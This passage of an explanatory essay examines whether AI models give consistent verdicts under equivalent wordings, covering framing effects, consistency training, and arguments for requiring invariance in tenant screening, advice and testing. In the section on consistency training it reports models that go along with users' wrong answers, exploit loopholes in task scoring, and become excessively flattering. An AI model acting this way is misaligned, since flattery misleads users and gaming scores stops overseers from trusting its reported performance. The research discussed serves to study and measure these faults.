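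It is less clear that the method gives a model more settled values. When Hwang and colleagues left out the shift towards w, temporal framing changed Llama's answers in 12.5 per cent of cases, compared with 13.3 per cent under the full method. When they kept the shift but did not remove the four directions, the rate rose to 45.6 per cent, well above the 30.2 per cent with no intervention. Much of the improvement therefore depends on removing the signals that distinguish soon from later and vivid from plain. Removing them could be dangerous in triage, where one patient may need treatment within the hour and another within the month. Changing the deadline while keeping the style of the text fixed would show whether the model still responds to it.

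Telling models to judge objectively made them more sensitive to wording in this experiment. Llama's overall rate of changed choices rose from 28.6 to 50.7 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if each choice were a coin toss. Hwang and colleagues observe that such prompts also shift the models' answers to the unframed scenarios.

### Training a model to give the same answer

Consistency training changes the model's parameters so that it answers a reworded prompt as it answered the original. Write x for the original prompt, x′ for the reworded one, and p_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to x. In one common version, the developer draws an answer y from the model before training, using the original prompt, and then adjusts θ to minimise

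E[−log p_θ(y | x′)],

where E is the average over prompts and answers. The loss is small when the trained model is likely to give the old answer to the new wording.

The result of training depends on which wording the developer treats as the original. For the model that chose the certain programme in 90 per cent of runs under "saved" and 30 per cent under "die", successful training yields about 90 per cent under both wordings if the "saved" version is the original, and about 30 per cent if the "die" version is. Both resulting models satisfy description invariance for this pair of wordings, and the loss gives no reason to prefer either.

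*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model towards its majority answer across 4 to 15 versions of a prompt, so no version has to be chosen as the original. On 11 datasets, training on some prompt formats improved both agreement and performance on formats left out of training. This is good evidence that the method generalises to new formats, though the majority answer can still reflect whichever kind of wording is most common in the set.

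Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a more general objective, which in the simplest case is to maximise

A(θ) + λ E[φ(x, y, x′, y′)].

Here y′ is the answer to x′, and φ is 0 if the two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. A measures how well the model does its ordinary task, and λ sets the weight of consistency. The first term is essential because a model that gives the same answer to every question gets a perfect score on the second. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), models trained only to agree across paraphrases of questions about medical images ended up giving one answer, such as "Yes", to every question. Adding a term for accuracy prevented this. But an accuracy term needs known correct answers, which are available for medical images but not for questions like whether to invest in a friend's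 startup.

The function φ must also treat answers as consistent when they express the same view in different words, such as "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?". If φ required the same word for both questions, training would teach the model to contradict itself in the way seen in the yes–no experiments.

Training has made models more consistent across ordinary paraphrases in tasks that have correct answers. *RoParQ* (2025) found that training small models on paraphrased questions made them about as consistent as much larger ones. For the models that score robots, penalising differences between paraphrases during training improved both consistency and accuracy, without the extra queries that averaging requires.

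### What consistency training teaches

Much of the closest analysis of consistency training concerns hints, such as a user's remark that "I believe the answer is B", rather than rewordings. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that two forms of the training made models less likely to go along with wrong suggestions without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. A hint adds something to the prompt, so ignoring it isn't the same as treating equivalent prompts alike. But the experiments do show whether the training teaches a model to judge what is relevant.

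Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much, even on the same questions. The models had learned to give hints less weight but were no better at telling good hints from bad.

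The training also generalised poorly. The hint always came before the question in training, and when Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. New kinds of hints also kept more of their influence than the kind used in training. Placing training hints in several positions helped the training generalise across positions, but did not make the models more selective.

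After training with one method, the smaller model answered D on 54 per cent of questions that contained no hint, which is close to the uniform answer that Pres and colleagues warn about. A model that tends to answer D will resist most hints for A, B or C without evaluating them, so part of the smaller model's apparent resistance was a bias towards D.

Consistency training can also make an existing fault more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to models with this and other faults. One method, which trains a model to have similar internal activations with and without a user's suggestion, raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers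 by an average of 18.8 percentage points. They explain that these models often gave faulty answers even without the suggestion, so the training copied the fault. The same method greatly reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. In Llama models that already had ordinary chatbot training, the seven methods had almost no net effect on agreement with users.

Consistency in one respect need not carry over to another. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, showed almost no bias between "yes" and "no" but a large bias when letters replaced the words. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model itself scored. The model became more decisive, but it accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5 per cent of cases compared with 5.2 before training. It sided with whichever party told the story about as often as before, in 44.0 per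 cent of cases compared with 45.3. Showing the untrained model four worked examples made it about as consistent as the trained model when the material was reordered, but raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. The model therefore can't earn the highest reward by ignoring every hint, and the trained models kept their performance when the hint was correct. A similar method for wording would mix pairs of prompts that differ only in phrasing with pairs in which a decisive fact changes. It would reward the model for keeping its answer in the first kind and changing it in the second.

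## Reasons for and against requiring invariance of AI systems

Making a model less sensitive to wording takes effort and can damage its other abilities, so anyone who requires it should have a reason. The trading argument is one reason, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) mentions that unstable preferences could expose AI systems to Dutch books and related security risks. But many systems never trade with anyone, so the case for requiring description invariance of them has to rest on what people use them for.

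### Predicting behaviour from a test

Developers test a model before release to learn how it will behave afterwards, which gives an argument for invariance:

1. A test contains only a few of the wordings that users will choose.
2. A result under one wording supports a prediction about the others only if the model behaves the same way under all of them.
3. So unless the model's behaviour is invariant, passing the test is weak evidence about how it will behave in use.

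Suppose a model recommends a dangerous combination of medicines in 1 per cent of runs under the tested wording, and 70 per cent of users word the question that way. Another 20 per cent use a wording that produces the bad advice in 5 per cent of runs, and the last 10 per cent use one that produces it in 30 per cent. Users then get bad advice 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.7 per cent of the time, nearly five times the tested rate. Running the test another 10,000 times with the same wording would only make the estimate of 1 per cent more precise.

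In general, if a share w of users choose the tested wording and the model fails at rate r under it, the overall failure rate can be anywhere between

wr and wr + (1 − w),

which is 0.7 to 30.7 per cent here. If the developer knew that rewording never moved the rate by more than 2 points, the most it could be is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 per cent.

So premise 2 is slightly too strong, because approximate invariance is enough. A developer could also do without invariance by testing a random sample of the wordings users choose, which would reveal the average of 4.7 per cent. But that average does not protect against a user who finds the worst wording and keeps using it, and it goes out of date when people start wording their questions differently. To infer anything about untested wordings from a single tested one, the developer needs to know that behaviour is at least roughly invariant.

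But invariance is not sufficient. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

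The researchers then gave 16 of the models ordinary tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women, or recommending neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. The questionnaire scores were at best weakly related to what the models did. For sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and community.

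Rewording the questionnaire more thoroughly would not have closed this gap. Disagreeing with a statement about women and writing a reference letter for a woman are different tasks, and description invariance does not constrain how a model's behaviour in one relates to its behaviour in the other.

The evidence for the gap has limits. With only 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Jung and colleagues also scored the letters by counting words associated with gender stereotypes, and the choice of measure can change the result. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's stated priorities for AI answers had almost no relationship to the answers they rated highly when researchers measured qualities of the text by formula. The relationship was positive when the researchers used other participants' impressions of the answers. A better measure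 of sexism in the letters might also agree better with the questionnaire.

### When stated preferences predict conduct

Some test answers do carry over. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models about 72 possible recipients of donations. Comparing recipients in pairs and ranking them in a list gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The models' preferences then predicted several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations, some much better than others:

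| Behaviour | Relationship to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Very strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
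| Completing longer tasks with software tools for a recipient's benefit | No significant effect in any model |

Asking a model which recipient it prefers is almost the same as asking it which one a user should support, so it isn't surprising that the answers agree. The effect on reading was tiny even where it was statistically significant. One model answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for its least-preferred recipient and 89.5 per cent for its favourite. The tests on longer tasks were too small to rule out an effect of that size.

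*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap between preference and effort. Seven models entered writing competitions in which a winning entry would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low, such as saving 60 giant pandas. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing the prize. The models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred, although telling them to try harder improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

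*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiment, goes too far in concluding that objectionable preferences found by paired choices are probably not a safety concern. Slama and colleagues found that a preference can determine which charity a model recommends even when it doesn't affect the quality of an essay.

Other experiments give reason to test behaviour directly. The three models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) appeared to care more about a partner's payoff and the environment when researchers elicited their preferences than when the models played strategic games. Asking a model to predict its own behaviour doesn't help much either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' reports about themselves matched a model's measured behaviour better than the model's own self-reports did (0.35 against 0.24).

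A useful test has to resemble the job the model will do. How far the result of such a test applies to other wordings depends on how invariant the model is.

### Whoever writes the prompt

Suppose a landlord uses a model to screen prospective tenants. The prompt can describe somebody who "paid the rent on time in ten of the past twelve months" or who "paid the rent late in two of the past twelve months". Both descriptions are accurate and equally complete. If the model accepts the tenant under the first and rejects them under the second, the landlord can obtain either verdict. The argument against such a model has three premises:

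1. If equivalent wordings produce different verdicts, whoever writes the prompt can choose the verdict by choosing the wording.
2. The writer often has an interest in the verdict, and the person it affects may never see the prompt.
3. Nobody with an interest in a verdict should be able to settle it without giving a reason.

The first premise depends on the size of the effect. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the chances in requests for advice, models rarely went from "yes" to "no", though they often moved to or from "uncertain". An answer of "uncertain" might be enough for a landlord who needed only an excuse to refuse. The landlord also doesn't have to predict which wording will work, because trying ten takes little effort.

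Invariance would stop the landlord from swaying the model through the wording of an accurate and complete description. That method is the hardest to detect, because an auditor would find no error or omission in the prompt. A sceptic could object that this still leaves plenty of control to the landlord, who could omit the ten good months or tell the model to be strict. But an auditor who compares the prompt with the tenant's records will notice a missing fact or a harsh instruction.

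### Treating like cases alike

The landlord need not intend anything. Two letting agents might write up two tenants with identical records, one in each style, and only one tenant would get the flat. That seems unfair to the other, for a reason that applies to human officials too:

1. A decision-maker should treat two people alike unless there is a relevant difference between them.
2. The words that somebody happened to use in recording a case are not a relevant difference.
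3. So a decision-maker should give the same verdict on two cases that differ only in those words.

Information leakage is a reason to doubt premise 2. An agent who writes "paid late" may have a bad impression of the tenant, and that impression might be accurate. But the tenant can't dispute an unrecorded impression the way they could dispute a recorded fact, which is a reason to ignore the wording even where it has some predictive value. A landlord who cared only about predicting late payments would not accept that reason, so the premise depends on a view about what people are owed as well as a view about evidence.

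Another objection is that if chance decides which agent writes the file, each tenant has the same chance of favourable wording. People accept lotteries when there isn't enough of something for everyone with an equal claim. But a landlord could hold an open lottery among equally good tenants, and the wording of files is seldom random. If some applicants write their own descriptions and fluent writers tend to choose the favourable phrase, the model will favour them.

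The argument also supports only a limited conclusion. A model that rejects both tenants treats them alike, so requiring invariance does not protect against a model that is uniformly harsh.

### One model with many users

A wording effect matters more when everyone consults the same adviser. This assumes that wording influences human advisers differently, so that some of their errors cancel out, and that a single model makes the same error for every user.

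Suppose 1,000 human advisers each serve 1,000 people, and a certain wording makes each adviser 10 percentage points more or less likely to say "no". If each adviser were independently equally likely to shift in either direction, the shifts would mostly cancel, typically leaving a net effect of about 3,000 answers out of a million. If one model served the same million people and the wording made it 10 percentage points more likely to say "no", it would give 100,000 extra "no" answers.

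The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* raises the general concern that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are correlated and their mistakes compound. Consulting a model from another provider may not help much, because the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, from ten providers, had similar preferences over questions and work tasks. However, similar preferences need not mean similar reactions to wording.

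This calculation's premise about people is weak. Human framing effects are systematic, and most of Tversky and Kahneman's students moved in the same direction, so human advisers' errors would cancel much less than in this calculation. Users also word their questions differently, which would cancel some of the model's errors too. The model compares worst with human advisers when a company builds one phrase into a form that everyone fills in. But the company can correct that form once for all its users, while retraining 1,000 advisers would take much longer.

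### Being consistently wrong

One objection is that a verdict should be right, and invariance doesn't make it so. Keeping rankings of outcomes the same under every wording would not have improved those of the models in the writing competitions, which were coherent but gave far more value to people from sub-Saharan Africa than to people from Western Europe, and far more to atheists and Muslims than to Christians.

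Invariance can also reduce accuracy. A model that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time under one wording and 70 per cent under another is more useful than one that answers correctly 60 per cent of the time under both, but a regulator who cared only about consistency would choose the less accurate model.

Supporters of the requirement can accept all this, because they treat invariance only as a minimum standard. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two descriptions of the same case, and the case has a single right answer, at least one verdict is wrong. A tester can know this without knowing which one. This check is most useful for moral and personal questions, where testers have no list of correct answers. In arithmetic or medicine, testers who have the correct answers can measure accuracy directly, and a perfectly accurate model would also be invariant.

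The reply doesn't justify training for consistency alone. Africa and Mani found that such training can make a fault more stable, so a developer still needs to check independently what the model has become consistent about.

### What an adviser should hear in a question

Another objection is that a person's wording is evidence of what they care about, so an adviser who ignores it gives worse advice. For example, someone who asks about a startup's chance of failure, rather than its chance of success, may be especially worried about their savings.

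This argument is persuasive for an adviser's first reply. An adviser might reasonably talk more about losses to someone who mentioned them, or begin by asking whether that person could manage without the money. But wording is weak evidence of a person's priorities. Suppose 60 per cent of people who mention failure put the safety of their savings first, compared with 40 per cent of those who mention success. An adviser who judged by the wording alone would misread 40 per cent of the people in each group, and asking one question would correct most of those mistakes.

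Once the person has answered, the original wording provides little further information. If two people have the same finances and both say they could lose the $8,000 without hardship, an adviser needs some other reason to recommend the investment only to the one who mentioned success. The objection therefore supports letting the conversation vary with the wording, but gives much less support to letting the recommendation vary once the relevant facts are known.

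The argument that wording reveals something about the user doesn't apply when the user didn't choose the words. For example, a bank's software may insert "40 per cent chance of loss" into every prompt, so a model would be wrong to read the phrase as a sign that the user is anxious.

### People whose own preferences shift

The hardest objection to requiring invariance is that a person may not have a single preference for the system to serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that it is unclear what aligning a system with a person means when their preferences conflict across contexts. Suppose a worker accepts a pension plan described as "keeping 80 per cent of your income" but rejects it when it is described as "giving up 20 per cent". An assistant that follows the worker's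 preferences will recommend the plan under the first description and advise against it under the second. If it instead gives the same advice both times, it will go against what the worker currently wants in one of the two cases.

There is also no neutral record of the worker's wishes to consult. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people told an AI agent what they wanted both by writing instructions and by making sample choices. When they then had to delegate to one of the two resulting agents, they picked the one that better matched their own decisions no more often than chance. Where the instructions and the choices conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions, so the user's choice of model may partly determine which the agent follows.

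Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of with the user's preferences, which suggests a reply to the objection. Even if the worker's preferences change with the description, the assistant can treat both descriptions alike. It can tell the worker that the plan means keeping 80 per cent and giving up 20, and that people often react differently to the two descriptions, and then let the worker decide.

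This works if the worker settles on an answer after seeing both descriptions. Some people won't. Many of Frisch's participants, for example, stood by different answers to the two versions of the disease problem. In that case the assistant has no settled preference to follow, and it should say so without choosing for the worker. An agent that has to act while the worker is away can't do this, so it needs to be told in advance which description to use.

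### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values the company intends for its general-access Claude models and is used in training them. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic lets Claude adapt its tone and style to the setting but asks that its underlying values stay constant. This is similar to description invariance, but a model could value honesty equally in every conversation and still recommend the startup under only one wording. Anthropic also acknowledges that "Claude’s behavior might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals".

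OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The section on flattery in the October 2025 edition included a rule that the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not vary with the user's phrasing (OpenAI, 2025). The rule applies to the 60 per cent chance of success, but it does not specify whether the recommendation based on that figure may change.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what the user wants. This favours an adviser that takes the user's wording into account.

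The revision also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider how a user might respond to "relevant information" or "overlooked consequences", and help the user reflect without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. It should also seek clarification where needed. Under this guidance, the assistant in the pension plan example would present both descriptions and leave the choice to the worker.

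Publishing a standard doesn't ensure that models meet it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited this. In OpenAI's own evaluations, later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. A single score for the whole Model Spec doesn't show how often a model's advice changes with the wording of the question.

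### Three possible requirements

A regulator or developer who accepts some of these arguments still has to decide what should stay the same when the wording changes. No system can recognise every equivalence, so in practice each version of the requirement below would apply to a stated list of rewordings.

| Requirement | What must match | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant verdicts | The model's first answer under each wording | An adviser can't respond to what the wording reveals |
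| Invariant final advice | The recommendation after the model has asked its questions and the user has answered | Somebody has to be there to answer |
| Invariance only in high-stakes decisions | Either of these, for serious decisions only | Somebody has to decide which decisions are serious |

Invariance of verdicts is the simplest version to test, and the arguments about prompt writers and like cases support it most directly. It suits the tenant's application, because the tenant isn't there to answer questions and the agent's choice of phrase shouldn't affect the verdict. The requirement fits the startup case less well, because a model that sensibly asked one user about their savings before recommending anything would fail. Like any consistency test, it also needs a companion test in which a decisive fact changes.

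To test final advice, an experimenter could write a profile of a user, including their savings, aims and ability to bear a loss. A program would play this user, begin the conversation with one wording or the other, and answer every question from the same profile. The experimenter would then compare the final recommendations, allowing for how often they differ between repeated runs with the same opening.

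A model might fail this test because different openings led it to ask different questions and so learn different facts. That should still count as a failure, because the user's phrasing would have determined which of their circumstances the model considered. The opening words also stay in the conversation and could keep influencing the model after the user has explained everything, which is a reason to test whether clarification removes the effect instead of assuming it does.

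One reason to require invariance only for serious decisions is the cost of testing. If a model's choice rates are near 50 per cent, measuring the gap between two wordings to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 runs of each wording, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 19,000. Few developers would pay for that precision on questions about restaurants, but they might for decisions about surgery.

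However, whether a decision counts as serious can depend on wording. A system that judges the stakes from the prompt might treat "a $900 loan" as minor and "a loan of a month's rent" as serious. The effects of small decisions can also add up when many people consult the same model. The stakes seem more useful for deciding how much answers may differ between equivalent descriptions than for deciding whether to require invariance.
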